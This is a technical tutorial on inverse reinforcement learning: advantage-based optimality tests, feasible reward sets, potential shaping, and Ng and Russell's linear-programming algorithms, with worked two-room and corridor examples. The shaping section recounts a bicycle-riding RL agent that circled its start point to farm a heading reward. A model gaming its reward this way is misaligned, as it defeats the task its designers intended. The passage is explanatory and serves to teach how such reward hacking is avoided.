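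The total gain from a change of policy depends on the new policy's discounted visits, but it is easy to use the old policy's by mistake. Suppose the random agent changes to a policy that pulls lever 1 in A and lever 2 in B, so that it alternates between the rooms. It gains 0.45 on each visit to A and loses 0.45 on each visit to B. Starting from A, the alternating agent makes 5.26 discounted visits to A and 4.74 to B, so the total gain is 0.24. Using the random agent's visits, 5.5 to A and 4.5 to B, would incorrectly give 0.45. Starting from B, the change makes the agent worse off by 0.24.

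### The test for an optimal policy

A policy π is optimal from every state exactly when no advantage is positive:

A^π(s,a) ≤ 0 for every state s and action a

Suppose first that no advantage is positive. Then g is zero or negative in every state for any other policy π′. The matrix (I − γP_π′)^(-1) has no negative entries, because its entries are expected discounted visit counts, so V^π′ − V^π is also zero or negative in every state. Therefore no stationary policy does better than π from any state. Policies that depend on the past can't do better either, since some stationary policy achieves the highest possible value from every state.

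Suppose that some action a has a positive advantage in some state s. Let π′ take a in s and follow π in every other state. Then g is A^π(s,a) in s and zero everywhere else. An agent that starts in s visits s at least once, so the value of s is at least A^π(s,a) higher under π′ than under π. No other state has a lower value under π′, so π is not optimal.

The random agent fails the test because lever 1 has an advantage of 0.45 in both rooms. If the agent switches to lever 1 in A but keeps tossing a coin in B, the value of A rises from 4.5 to 6.21. The rise is well above 0.45 because the agent gains again each time it returns to A. The value of B also rises, from 5.5 to 6.90, even though the agent behaves the same way there as before.

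The expert passes the test because its advantages are 0 and −0.9. These four comparisons are enough to show that it beats every alternative, including policies that deviate at every step or in a complicated pattern. The test avoids far more comparisons in larger problems. With 20 states and two actions, there are more than a million deterministic policies but only 40 advantages.

The test requires a policy to be optimal from every state, including states the agent never reaches. An agent that pulls lever 1 in B and lever 2 in A does as well as the expert if it starts in B, because it never leaves B. Its policy still fails the test, because the policy's value in A is 0 and lever 1 has an advantage of 9 there.

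In the inverse problem, the test can reject candidate rewards, which the expectation equation could not. Under the earlier candidate that gives −1 for each step in B, always pulling lever 1 has a value of −9 in A. Pulling lever 2 once in A and lever 1 for ever after has a value of 0.9 × (−9) = −8.1. Lever 2 therefore has an advantage of 0.9, and a maximiser would not have behaved as the expert did. A candidate that also subtracted at least 0.9 for each pull of lever 2 would pass the test.

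Songhwai Oh's robot-learning slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, begin Ng and Russell's proof with a form of this test, that the expert's action in each state must maximise Q^π. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) likewise defines the rewards compatible with an expert as those under which no action has a positive advantage.

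They also show how the test can go wrong if the expert is not maximising expected discounted reward. In their example, a ship's captain can sail to ports worth 10, 5 or 1, and entering shark-infested water costs 100. The ship always goes where the captain steers, so the best policy is to sail straight to the most valuable port along a narrow safe path. But the captain is under mental strain and expects to make mistakes, so heads for the second-best port, which has a more forgiving route. Under the captain's true reward, some action has a positive advantage over this policy, so a learner that applied the test would rule out the true reward, however many voyages it observed.

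### Improving a policy

The test also explains why Howard's policy iteration works. Its improvement step switches the policy in each state to an action with the largest Q^π, and therefore the largest advantage. The average advantage g is then zero or positive in every state, so the new policy is at least as good as the old one from every state. If any advantage was positive, the new policy is strictly better from at least one state, and the algorithm never returns to the old one. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so the improvements must end, and they end only when no advantage is positive.

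This guarantee assumes exact values. Kakade and Langford note that if the state values are approximate, with errors of up to ε, switching to the new policy in every state at once can lower the policy's value by as much as 2γε/(1 − γ), or 18ε at γ = 0.9. They propose following the new policy with a small probability α and the old policy otherwise. For a small enough α, this is an improvement as long as the new policy's advantages are positive on average over the states that the old policy visits, even if some of the new choices are bad.

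### Q^π is not Q*

The letter Q also commonly stands for the *optimal* state-action value Q*(s,a), the expected return from taking a first and then acting as well as possible. It satisfies a different recursion:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q*(s′,a′)

Q^π and Q* are equal for an optimal policy such as the expert's. Q*(A,1) is 9, but the random agent's Q^π(A,1) is only 4.95, because the agent goes back to tossing a coin after the first pull.

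The two functions can rank the same actions differently. Suppose the first lever in room A now charges a fee of 2, and all other rewards stay the same. Paying once to reach B and staying there is worth −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7, so an optimal agent pays. The random agent's values are −1 in A and 1 in B. For this agent, lever 1 in A is worth −2 + 0.9 × 1 = −1.1 and lever 2 is worth 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. Lever 2 is better for the random agent because it will soon leave B again, too early to make up for the fee.

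Policy iteration needs two rounds to find the optimal policy here. The first switches the agent to lever 1 in B and lever 2 in A, so that it stays wherever it starts, with values of 0 in A and 10 in B. Now that B is worth 10, paying the fee in A has an advantage of 7, so the second round switches A to lever 1. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) states the general rule that if an agent always takes the action that some function Q rates highest, the resulting policy's state-action values equal Q only if Q was already Q*.

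Confusing the two functions also spoils the recovery of the reward. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives the formula that goes with Q*:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q(s′,a′)

Applying this to the Q^π of a policy that isn't optimal subtracts too much, because the maximum exceeds V^π(s′) by the largest advantage available in s′. For the random agent under the original reward, without the fee, each recovered reward is too low by 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405. The error is the same for every state and action here only because the largest advantage is the same in both rooms. In general the largest advantage varies between states, so the differences between recovered rewards are wrong too.

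A policy can also have Q^π = Q* without being optimal. Belomestny and colleagues state that a stationary policy is optimal if and only if its Q^π satisfies the recursion for Q*, but the "if" fails when there is a state that no action leads to. Suppose the example also had a lobby with a reward of 0, where lever 1 leads to B and lever 2 to A, and which the agent can never re-enter. An agent that pulls lever 2 in the lobby and lever 1 from then on has the same state-action values as an optimal agent, because no state-action value depends on what the policy does in the lobby. But it gets 8.1 from the lobby when it could get 9. The advantage test detects the mistake, because lever 1 has an advantage of 9 − 8.1 = 0.9 in the lobby.

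Q^π is also more convenient than Q* for testing a candidate reward. Finding Q* requires solving a non-linear equation for each candidate, whereas the learner can compute (I − γP^π)^(-1) once and then obtain the advantages under any candidate by multiplication and subtraction.

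## The set of rewards that make an observed policy optimal

The advantage test checks one candidate reward at a time. Because advantages are linear in the reward, the same test can also describe the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward under which the observed policy is optimal in the given environment.

### Ng and Russell's theorem

In the setting of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, with a deterministic expert and a state-only reward R(s), label the actions so that the expert takes action a₁ in every state. This loses no generality, because the labels can differ between states. For an expert that pulls lever 1 in A and lever 2 in B, one swaps the two labels in B. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities for an agent that always takes a₁, and Pₐ the matrix for an agent that always takes some other action a. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when,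 for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)^(-1) R ≥ 0

meaning that no entry of this vector is negative.

The proof starts from the advantage test. The expert always takes a₁, so V(s) = Q(s,a₁), and no advantage is positive exactly when Q(s,a₁) ≥ Q(s,a) for every state s and action a. Writing out both sides gives

R(s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a₁) V(s′) ≥ R(s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The agent collects R(s) whichever action it takes, so R(s) cancels. Dividing by γ and stacking the inequalities for all states gives

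P₁V ≥ PₐV

V is the value of always taking a₁, so V = (I − γP₁)^(-1)R. Substituting this and moving all terms to one side gives the theorem. Every step is reversible, so the condition is necessary and sufficient.

Songhwai Oh's slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove R(s) and γ in a single step without stating that this requires γ > 0. When γ = 0, the next state has no effect on value, so every policy is optimal under every state-only reward, but the inequality in the theorem can fail.

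The inverse matrix contains the expert's discounted visits to each state, and P₁ − Pₐ is the difference between the two actions' next-state probabilities. Entry (s, s′) of their product is therefore the number of extra discounted visits the expert makes to s′ by taking a₁ instead of a in s and then following its usual policy. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) uses the inverse's power series to write this product as a sum of the effects of one deviation on the expert's state one step later, two steps later and so on.

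In the two-room example, lever 1 leads to B. Starting there, the expert makes 0 discounted visits to A and 10 to B. Lever 2 leads to A, and starting there the expert makes 1 and 9. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (−1, 1) in both rows, so the theorem reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). If the reward depends only on the room, we can infer from the behaviour only that the expert likes B at least as much as A.

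The set of rewards that make an observed policy optimal depends on the transition probabilities as well as the policy. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) gives the example of a person who prefers a treasure to a carrot but recommends a different path because the treasure is very hard to reach. A learner that didn't know this would get the person's preferences wrong.

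### A three-room corridor

With three rooms in a row, the theorem gives less obvious conditions. The agent can move left or right by one room, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. The expert always moves right, and γ = 0.9. Its values are

V₃ = 10R₃

V₂ = R₂ + 9R₃

V₁ = R₁ + 0.9R₂ + 8.1R₃

In room 3, moving right keeps the expert in room 3 and moving left leads to room 2, so the theorem requires V₃ ≥ V₂. In room 1, it requires V₂ ≥ V₁. In room 2, it requires V₃ ≥ V₁, which follows from the other two. Substituting the values leaves two conditions:

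R₂ ≤ R₃

R₁ ≤ 0.1R₂ + 0.9R₃

| Rewards (R₁, R₂, R₃) | V₁ | V₂ | V₃ | Is always moving right optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 8.1 | 9 | 10 | Yes |
| (0, 0.5, 1) | 8.55 | 9.5 | 10 | Yes |
| (0, −5, 1) | 3.6 | 4 | 10 | Yes |
| (0, −10, 1) | −0.9 | −1 | 10 | No |
| (0.95, 0, 1) | 9.05 | 9 | 10 | No |

The first three rewards differ in whether room 2 is neutral, pleasant or painful. The expert spends only one step there on its way to room 3, so its behaviour doesn't show which is correct. With R₁ = 0 and R₃ = 1, the reward in room 2 can be anything from −9 to 1. In the last row, room 3 still has the highest reward, but an optimal agent in room 1 would stay there because the slightly higher reward in room 3 doesn't make up for the step through room 2.

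### Rewards that fit too easily

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the theorem's condition for any policy, since every entry of the vector is then 0. So does any other constant reward. The expert's discounted visits total ten from any state, so the extra visits in each row of the product sum to zero, as in (−1, 1), and multiplying the row by a constant reward gives zero. For the same reason, adding a constant to a feasible reward leaves it feasible.

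Komanduru and Honorio treat each row as a point in space and ask whether some plane through the origin has all the points on one side. They distinguish three cases, and say that in the first, where the origin is in the interior of the points' convex hull, no reward except zero makes the policy optimal. This case can't occur, because the entries of every row add up to zero. All the points therefore lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, so their hull has no interior, and constant rewards always make the policy optimal.

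When rewards depend only on the state, sometimes only constant rewards make the observed policy optimal. Suppose an expert in the two rooms pulls lever 1 in A and lever 2 in B, so that it alternates between them forever. Its choice in A requires V(B) ≥ V(A), and its choice in B requires V(A) ≥ V(B). The two values must therefore be equal, and so must the two rewards, which means the expert doesn't care which room it is in.

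A tighter restriction on the reward can exclude the constants too. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) shows that when rewards must be weighted sums of given features, the feasible set may contain only the zero reward. Suppose the reward for the expert that always pulls lever 1 must be θ times a single feature, which equals 10 for lever 1 in A, −1 for lever 1 in B and 0 for lever 2. The expert's choice in A requires θ ≥ 0 and its choice in B requires θ ≤ 0, so θ = 0. In such a case, the learner should check whether its features are adequate before concluding that the expert is indifferent.

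### Rewards that depend on the action

If the reward can depend on the action, there is a formula that generates the entire feasible set. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, call the advantage test an implicit description of the set, and derive an explicit one from it. A reward is feasible exactly when

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − ξ(s,a)

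for some numbers V(s) and ξ(s,a). The numbers V(s) are arbitrary. Each ξ(s,a) is zero if the expert takes action a in state s, and zero or positive if it doesn't.

To prove this, first suppose that r is feasible. Let V be the expert's values under r, and let ξ(s,a) = −A(s,a). Substituting Q(s,a) = V(s) − ξ(s,a) into the reward-recovery formula gives the formula above. No advantage is positive, so ξ is never negative. The advantages average to zero over the expert's own actions, so each of those advantages must be zero.

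Conversely, any V and ξ that obey the rules give, through the formula, a reward r that makes the expert's policy optimal. Averaging r over the expert's actions removes ξ and leaves r_π = V − γP_πV. This is the Bellman expectation equation, which has exactly one solution, so V is the expert's value function under r. Then Q(s,a) = V(s) − ξ(s,a), so every advantage is −ξ(s,a), and the policy passes the optimality test.

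In the two rooms, the learner can choose four numbers, V(A), V(B), ξ(A,2) and ξ(B,2), and there are four unknown rewards. The number of choices also equals the number of rewards for any other deterministic expert. With n states and k actions, there are n values and n(k − 1) penalties ξ, for a total of nk choices, and there are nk rewards. The observed policy therefore determines none of the rewards and only requires the penalties to be nonnegative.

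| V(A), V(B) | ξ for lever 2 in A, B | r(A,1) | r(A,2) | r(B,1) | r(B,2) | What the expert cares about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 10 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Likes B |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | Dislikes lever 2 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 | Likes lever 1, dislikes lever 2 |
| −9, −10 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 | Dislikes both B and lever 2 |

The first row is the example's original reward. For instance, r(B,2) = 10 − 0.9 × 9 − 0.9 = 1. The second row gives 0 for whatever the expert does and −1 for everything else, a rule that works in every environment. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) uses this rule to show that a learner can always find at least one reward that explains the actions it has seen. The second row's reward doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, and it contains no more information than the policy itself. The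 last row is the earlier candidate that punishes B, with a penalty on lever 2 large enough to keep the expert from leaving B.

If someone swapped where the two levers lead, as in the earlier rewiring example, only the first reward would make an agent switch to lever 2. Metelli and colleagues study how well a recovered reward works in a new environment, and they have to assume that every reward feasible in the old environment is also feasible in the new one. The rewired rooms violate this assumption if the expert likes B.

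Restricting the reward to states removes the freedom to choose ξ. The formula must then give the same reward for every action in a state, which forces

ξ(s,a) = γ Σ_s′ [P(s′|s,a₁) − P(s′|s,a)] V(s′)

Requiring this to be zero or positive gives Ng and Russell's theorem again. In the two-room example, V = (9, 10), so ξ = 0.9 × (10 − 9) = 0.9.

Lindner and colleagues extend both descriptions to problems with a deadline and no discounting, where V, ξ and the reward may all change from step to step. Their printed formula adds the expected next value when it should subtract it. An agent that earns 1 at each of its last two steps has values 2 and 1 at those steps, so the reward at the first of them is 2 − 1 = 1, whereas the printed formula gives 2 + 1 = 3.

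### Potential shaping

The terms in V have a second use in reinforcement learning, where designers add extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. These rewards can also teach it the wrong behaviour. Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a 1998 example in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle for heading towards a goal, but did not punish it for heading away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

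In a 1999 paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed how to add rewards safely. Choose any function φ of the state, called a *potential*, and change the reward to

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + φ(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) φ(s′)

Along any run of states, the added amounts cancel except for the first:

[φ(s₀) − γφ(s₁)] + γ[φ(s₁) − γφ(s₂)] + γ²[φ(s₂) − γφ(s₃)] + … = φ(s₀)

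The agent can't change its starting state, so it can't gain anything by going in circles. Shaping raises every policy's value in s, and each of its state-action values in s, by φ(s), so all advantages stay the same. Klassen, who uses the opposite sign for the potential, notes that shaping therefore preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones.

In the explicit formula, V is the potential that shapes a starting reward of −ξ(s,a). Every feasible reward is thus a shaped version of a reward that is zero for the expert's actions and zero or less for all others. If ξ is zero everywhere, the reward is pure shaping and makes every policy optimal. A constant reward c is one example, with potential c/(1 − γ) in every state.

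Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than shaping and multiplication by a positive number may make an optimal policy suboptimal. The converse is about changes that keep optimal policies optimal whatever the transition probabilities are. In the inverse problem the transition probabilities are fixed, so the converse does not imply that all feasible rewards are shaped and rescaled versions of each other.

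For example, suppose we subtract 10 from r(A,2) in the original two-room reward. Always pulling lever 1 is still optimal, because the change only makes an unused action worse. No potential produces this change. Keeping r(B,1) unchanged requires φ(B) = 0.9φ(B), so φ(B) = 0. Keeping r(A,1) unchanged requires φ(A) = 0.9φ(B), so φ(A) = 0 too. But the change affects behavior in the rewired rooms, where reaching B from A requires lever 2. An agent in A would stay there, because it would lose 10 by moving to a room worth 10 one step later, or 9 after discounting.

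*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by describing all the changes to the reward that preserve the optimal policies in a given task. The feasible set is larger than the set of rewards these changes produce, because the observed policy only has to be one of the optimal policies. For example, the feasible set includes the zero reward, which makes every policy optimal.

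### The geometry of the set

The feasibility conditions are linear inequalities with no constant term. If two rewards satisfy them, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. The feasible set is therefore a *convex cone*. In the corridor, the possible rewards (R₁, R₂, R₃) fill a three-dimensional space, and each of the two conditions excludes half of it. The two boundary planes intersect in the line of constant rewards, so the feasible set is a wedge with that line as its edge. If one drew the three rewards independently from the same normal distribution, about 32 per cent of the draws would land in the wedge.

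The feasible set is a cone, so it is unbounded, and one can't take an average over it without first restricting it to a bounded part, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*.

The cone is also connected to linear programming, which maximises a linear function subject to linear constraints. For a given starting state, let d(s,a) be the share of an agent's discounted steps spent taking action a in state s. When the expert starts in A, d(A,1) = 0.1, d(B,1) = 0.9 and d(s,2) = 0 for every state s.

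A policy's value is proportional to Σ d(s,a) r(s,a), so finding an optimal policy means choosing the shares that maximise this sum. The shares can't be negative, and each state's share has to match the rate at which the agent arrives there:

Σₐ d(s′,a) = (1 − γ)μ(s′) + γ Σ_s,a P(s′|s,a) d(s,a)

where μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The shares that meet these constraints form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, whose corners belong to deterministic policies. For a start in A, it is a triangle. One corner belongs to the expert, another to an agent that alternates between the rooms, and the third to an agent that stays in A. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe the feasible rewards as those for which no point of the polytope has a higher weighted sum than the expert's. In geometry, this is the *normal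 cone* at the expert's corner.

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual. Here the dual is to choose numbers V(s) that minimise (1 − γ) Σ μ(s)V(s), subject to

V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

for every state and action. Let ξ(s,a) be the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. Combining this with the constraint on the shares shows that the dual's objective exceeds the original objective by Σ d(s,a) ξ(s,a). The duality theorem of linear programming says that the expert is optimal exactly when some V reduces this gap to zero. Since neither d nor ξ can be negative, ξ must be zero wherever the expert's share is positive. This is the explicit formula again, and the penalties are the slack in the dual's constraints.

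Kim and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the rewards to be nonnegative and sum to 1. The set still contains the constant reward, which is one quarter for each state-action pair in the two rooms. They warn that an algorithm that imposes only the feasibility constraints may return this constant reward.

### Experts that randomise or slip

When a strict maximiser randomises between several actions, every one of them must be optimal. Metelli and colleagues cover this case by requiring an advantage of zero for each action the expert takes with positive probability. This fixes more of the penalties in the explicit formula at zero and leaves fewer numbers free. For the agent that tosses a coin in both rooms, all four penalties are zero and only V(A) and V(B) remain free. The feasible rewards are pure shaping, so a learner who assumes this agent is a maximiser has to conclude that the agent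 is indifferent between all policies. The original reward, 1 in B and 0 in A, is no longer feasible.

If every unused action has a strictly negative advantage, a deterministic expert's policy is the only optimal one. Metelli and colleagues state this without limiting it to deterministic experts, but it doesn't hold for an expert that randomises. If two actions both have zero advantage, the agent can mix them in any proportion, or use only one, and do equally well.

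The randomness may also come from mistakes. Suppose the expert in the corridor moves right nine times out of ten and left otherwise. If the learner assumes this behaviour is optimal, both actions must be optimal in every room, so the only feasible state-only rewards are constants. If the learner knows that the moves to the left are slips, it should treat moving right as the intended policy. Its next step depends on whether the expert takes its own slips into account.

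If the expert plans as though it never slips, the two earlier conditions still apply. If it allows for slips, they belong in the transition probabilities, so that aiming right leads right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1, and the reverse for aiming left. Working through the theorem with these probabilities gives

R₁ ≤ 0.19R₂ + 0.81R₃

0.09R₁ + 0.91R₂ ≤ R₃

The reward (0, −5, 1) is no longer feasible, because 0.19 × (−5) + 0.81 = −0.14 is less than 0. An expert that knew it would keep slipping back into room 2, where the reward is −5, would do better to stay in room 1. The reward (0, 1.05, 1) becomes feasible, even though room 2 has the highest reward. Room 3 is better to stay in because a slip from there can't lead to room 1.

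### Experts whose policy is only partly known

Sometimes the data include the expert's actions in only some states. A reward is then feasible if some choice of actions in the remaining states gives a policy that is optimal for that reward. Each choice gives a convex cone of rewards, and the feasible set is the union of these cones, so it may not be convex.

Suppose the learner knows only that the expert pulls lever 1 in A. One reward gives 0.8 for lever 2 in A and 1 for lever 1 in B. Staying in A has value 8, but going to B and staying there has value 9, so lever 1 is optimal in A. A second reward gives 0.8 for lever 2 in A and 2 for lever 2 in B. Alternating between the rooms then has value 9.47 from A, so lever 1 is optimal again. The average of the two rewards gives 0.8 for lever 2 in A, and 0.5 and 1 for levers 1 and 2 in B. Staying in A still has value 8, but leaving has value at most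 7.38, so lever 1 is no longer optimal. A learner that knows only part of the policy therefore can't safely average feasible rewards, because the average may not be feasible.

Actions are often missing because the expert never visits some states. *Offline Inverse RL* compares two definitions of the feasible set for this situation. The older one, which Metelli and colleagues use, requires the expert's policy to be optimal from every state. The newer one only requires the policy to maximize expected return from the expert's starting states. Every reward that meets the older definition also meets the newer one, and the two sets are the same if the expert visits every state.

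The newer set can be considerably larger. Suppose the corridor expert starts in room 3 and always moves right, so it never leaves the room. To compare this with moving left, the learner needs to know what the agent would do in room 2, where it has never seen the agent act. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the expert's action must be at least as good as the alternatives whatever the agent would do in the unvisited states. If the agent would return immediately from room 2, this requires R₂ ≤ R₃. If it would continue to room 1 and stay there, this requires 0.9R₁ + 0.1R₂ ≤ R₃. These two conditions also cover every other way of leaving room 3.

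The reward (2, −10, 1) satisfies both, even though room 1's reward is twice room 3's. Staying in room 3 is worth 10. Crossing to room 1 and staying there is worth only 1 − 9 + 16.2 = 8.2, because the agent must first pass through room 2, where the reward is −10. The older definition excludes this reward, since an optimal agent in room 1 would not move right. In the explicit formula, the newer definition allows positive penalties for *every* action in an unvisited state, because the expert's share of time there is zero.

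Lazzati and colleagues argue for the newer definition when the goal is a policy that performs well from the same starting states. The expert's choices elsewhere don't affect that performance, and the learner can't infer them from a record of the expert's behaviour. The extra rewards matter if the starting state changes. An agent with reward (2, −10, 1) would stay in room 1 if placed there, but an agent with (0, 0, 1) would walk to room 3. Even under the newer definition, the learner has to know the transition probabilities in rooms the expert never enters, since the second condition depends on where the left-hand door of room 2 leads.

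## Picking one reward from the set

Planning with an inferred reward usually requires a single reward, but the feasible set contains infinitely many. Every reward in the set makes the observed behaviour optimal, so the behaviour gives no basis for choosing between them. Any rule for picking one therefore adds an assumption, such as that mistakes would have greatly reduced the expert's return, that most states have zero reward, or that rewards follow a certain probability distribution.

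### The margin-maximising linear program

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* picks a reward that distinguishes the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains the two preferences behind this choice. The expert's action should be much better than the next best action, and the rewards should be small, with as few non-zero entries as possible.

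For a state-only reward R and an expert that always takes a₁, let G(s,a) be the entry for state s in (P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)^(-1) R, the vector from Ng and Russell's theorem. A single deviation to a costs the expert γG(s,a). The program is

maximise Σ_s min_{a≠a₁} G(s,a) − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

subject to G(s,a) ≥ 0 for every state s and every other action a, and |R(s)| ≤ Rmax for every state s.

The first constraint is the theorem's optimality condition. The bound Rmax is needed to keep the objective finite, because doubling a reward doubles all its gaps. To make the program linear, one replaces each minimum with a new variable that cannot exceed any gap in that state, and treats the absolute values similarly. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, still uses Ng and Russell's formulation to represent IRL in a survey of 30 applications.

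In the two rooms, both entries of the vector are R(B) − R(A), so the objective is

2[R(B) − R(A)] − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|)

Each unit that R(B) rises above zero adds 2 to the objective and subtracts λ from it, and so does each unit that R(A) falls below zero. If λ is below 2, the program sets both rewards at the bound and returns (−Rmax, Rmax). If λ is above 2, it returns zero in both rooms. If λ is exactly 2, all rewards with R(A) ≤ 0 ≤ R(B) tie for the optimum, including the original reward of 0 in A and 1 in B.

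The penalty therefore switches the reward on or off rather than shrinking it gradually. This holds in any environment, because doubling a reward doubles both its gaps and its penalty. If some feasible reward scores above zero, scaling it up raises the score until an entry reaches Rmax. Otherwise, a reward of zero is optimal. Since the learner chooses both λ and Rmax, the size of the returned reward does not measure how much the expert cares.

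In larger problems, the penalty also affects which states get a reward. For the corridor expert that always moves right, the gaps add up to −2R₁ − 1.8R₂ + 3.8R₃, so each room's reward drops to zero at a different λ. With Rmax = 1, the program returns:

| λ | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.8 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Between 1.8 and 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Between 2 and 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

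The third row gives the simplest explanation, that the expert is heading for room 3. This is a sensible guess if most states are neutral. But if the expert's reward were (0, −5, 1), with a penalty for crossing room 2, no choice of λ and Rmax would recover it.

The L1-regularised support-vector method of Komanduru and Honorio swaps the objective and the constraint. It minimises the sum of absolute rewards while requiring every gap to be at least 1. This removes the switch, since a reward of zero everywhere no longer meets the constraint. In the corridor it returns (−0.1, 0, 1). The reward in room 1 is negative only because (0, 0, 1) would give a gap of 0.9 there, below the required 1. The required gap now sets the scale of the rewards, instead of Rmax.

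### Features and sampled trajectories

With very many states, the learner can't choose a separate reward for each. Ng and Russell's second algorithm writes the reward as a weighted sum of given features:

R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s)

The value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so V = α₁V₁ + … + α_dV_d, where V_i is the expert's value function when φ_i alone is the reward. The learner computes each V_i once, and every optimality condition is then a linear inequality in the weights. Infinitely many states give infinitely many inequalities, so in that case the program uses only a finite sample of states.

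The features may be too limited for any reward except zero to satisfy all the inequalities. The program therefore allows violations but counts them double. With

p(x) = x if x ≥ 0, and p(x) = 2x if x < 0,

it maximises the sum over the sampled states of the smallest p(G(s,a)), subject to |α_i| ≤ 1.

In the previous section's example, a single action-dependent feature with weight θ left zero as the only feasible reward. The expert's action beats the alternative by 0.1θ in room A and by −10.9θ in room B, so one gap is always negative unless θ = 0. With the double penalty, θ = −1 scores 10.9 − 0.2 = 10.7, the highest score available. The learner therefore returns a reward under which the expert's choice is much better than the alternative in B but a slight mistake in A. Whether this is better than returning zero depends on whether the expert might really have made that mistake.

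*Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) enforces the constraints only at randomly drawn state-action pairs, minimises a single allowance ε for violations, and gives probabilistic guarantees for the result. It also warns that the choice of sampling distribution is crucial.

Ng and Russell's third algorithm, for sampled trajectories from a starting state s₀, keeps a list of candidate policies π₁, …, π_k, which begins with one random policy, and repeats two steps:

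1. Choose weights that maximise Σ_i p(V^E(s₀) − V^π_i(s₀)), where V^E is the expert's value, subject to |α_i| ≤ 1. The learner estimates all these values by averaging discounted features along trajectories.
2. Find an optimal policy for the resulting reward, and add it to the list.

The algorithm needs only the features of the states the expert visits. The Gradient says the learner also knows the rewards along the expert's trajectories, but then the learner would have no reward to infer.

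In the two rooms, let the features indicate the room, so that the weights are R(A) and R(B). Suppose the expert starts in A and the first candidate always pulls lever 2. The expert makes 1 discounted visit to A and 9 to B, while the candidate makes 10 to A and none to B. The expert's value therefore exceeds the candidate's by 9R(B) − 9R(A), which the program maximizes by setting R(A) = −1 and R(B) = 1. The optimal policy for this reward is to always pull lever 1, which matches the expert.

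The doubled penalty matters once there are several candidates. Suppose that under one reward the expert beats one candidate by 3 and loses to another by 1, while under a second reward it beats both by 0.6. The first reward scores 3 − 2 = 1 and the second scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the program chooses the second, although the expert's total lead is smaller under that reward.

### Tests of the three algorithms

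Ng and Russell tested each algorithm on a small problem whose reward they knew. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, by Shaz-5, describes the three designs and reports a reproduction.

The first problem is a 5 × 5 grid. The agent starts in the lower-left square and tries to reach the upper-right square, where the episode ends. It can move in four directions, but 30 per cent of the time it moves in a random direction. The algorithm receives the full policy and the transition probabilities. Ng and Russell's true reward is non-zero only in the goal square, which suits a rule that favours few non-zero rewards. The Gradient shows that the inferred reward became simpler as λ increased. In Shaz-5's reproduction, the inferred reward closely approximated the true one.

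The second problem is the mountain car, in which a car in a valley must reach the top of a hill. The state is the car's position and velocity, both continuous. The true reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the goal, without discounting. The learner represented the reward as a weighted sum of 26 bell-shaped (Gaussian) functions of position alone. The true reward doesn't depend on velocity either, so this choice of functions gave the learner correct information about the reward in advance. Shaz-5 reports that the result captured the structure of the true reward.

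The third problem tests the trajectory algorithm on a continuous version of the grid, a square with sides of length 1. Each action moves the agent 0.2 in the chosen direction, plus noise. The true reward is 1 in the corner where both coordinates are at least 0.8, and 0 elsewhere. Shaz-5 describes the reproduction's solutions with two-dimensional Gaussian features as reasonable.

All three true rewards are simple, with one special region and the same reward everywhere else. The results show that the algorithms work when their assumptions hold, but none of the experiments tests an expert with many small likes and dislikes.

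### Matching the expert's performance

People can often demonstrate a task more easily than they can specify its reward. In *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) asks what a person riding a bicycle is optimising. In *apprenticeship learning*, the learner only needs to perform the task as well as the demonstrator, so it may not have to find the true reward.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is w·φ(s), a weighted sum of k known features that each lie between 0 and 1. They define a policy's *feature expectations* as its expected discounted feature totals:

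μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … | π]

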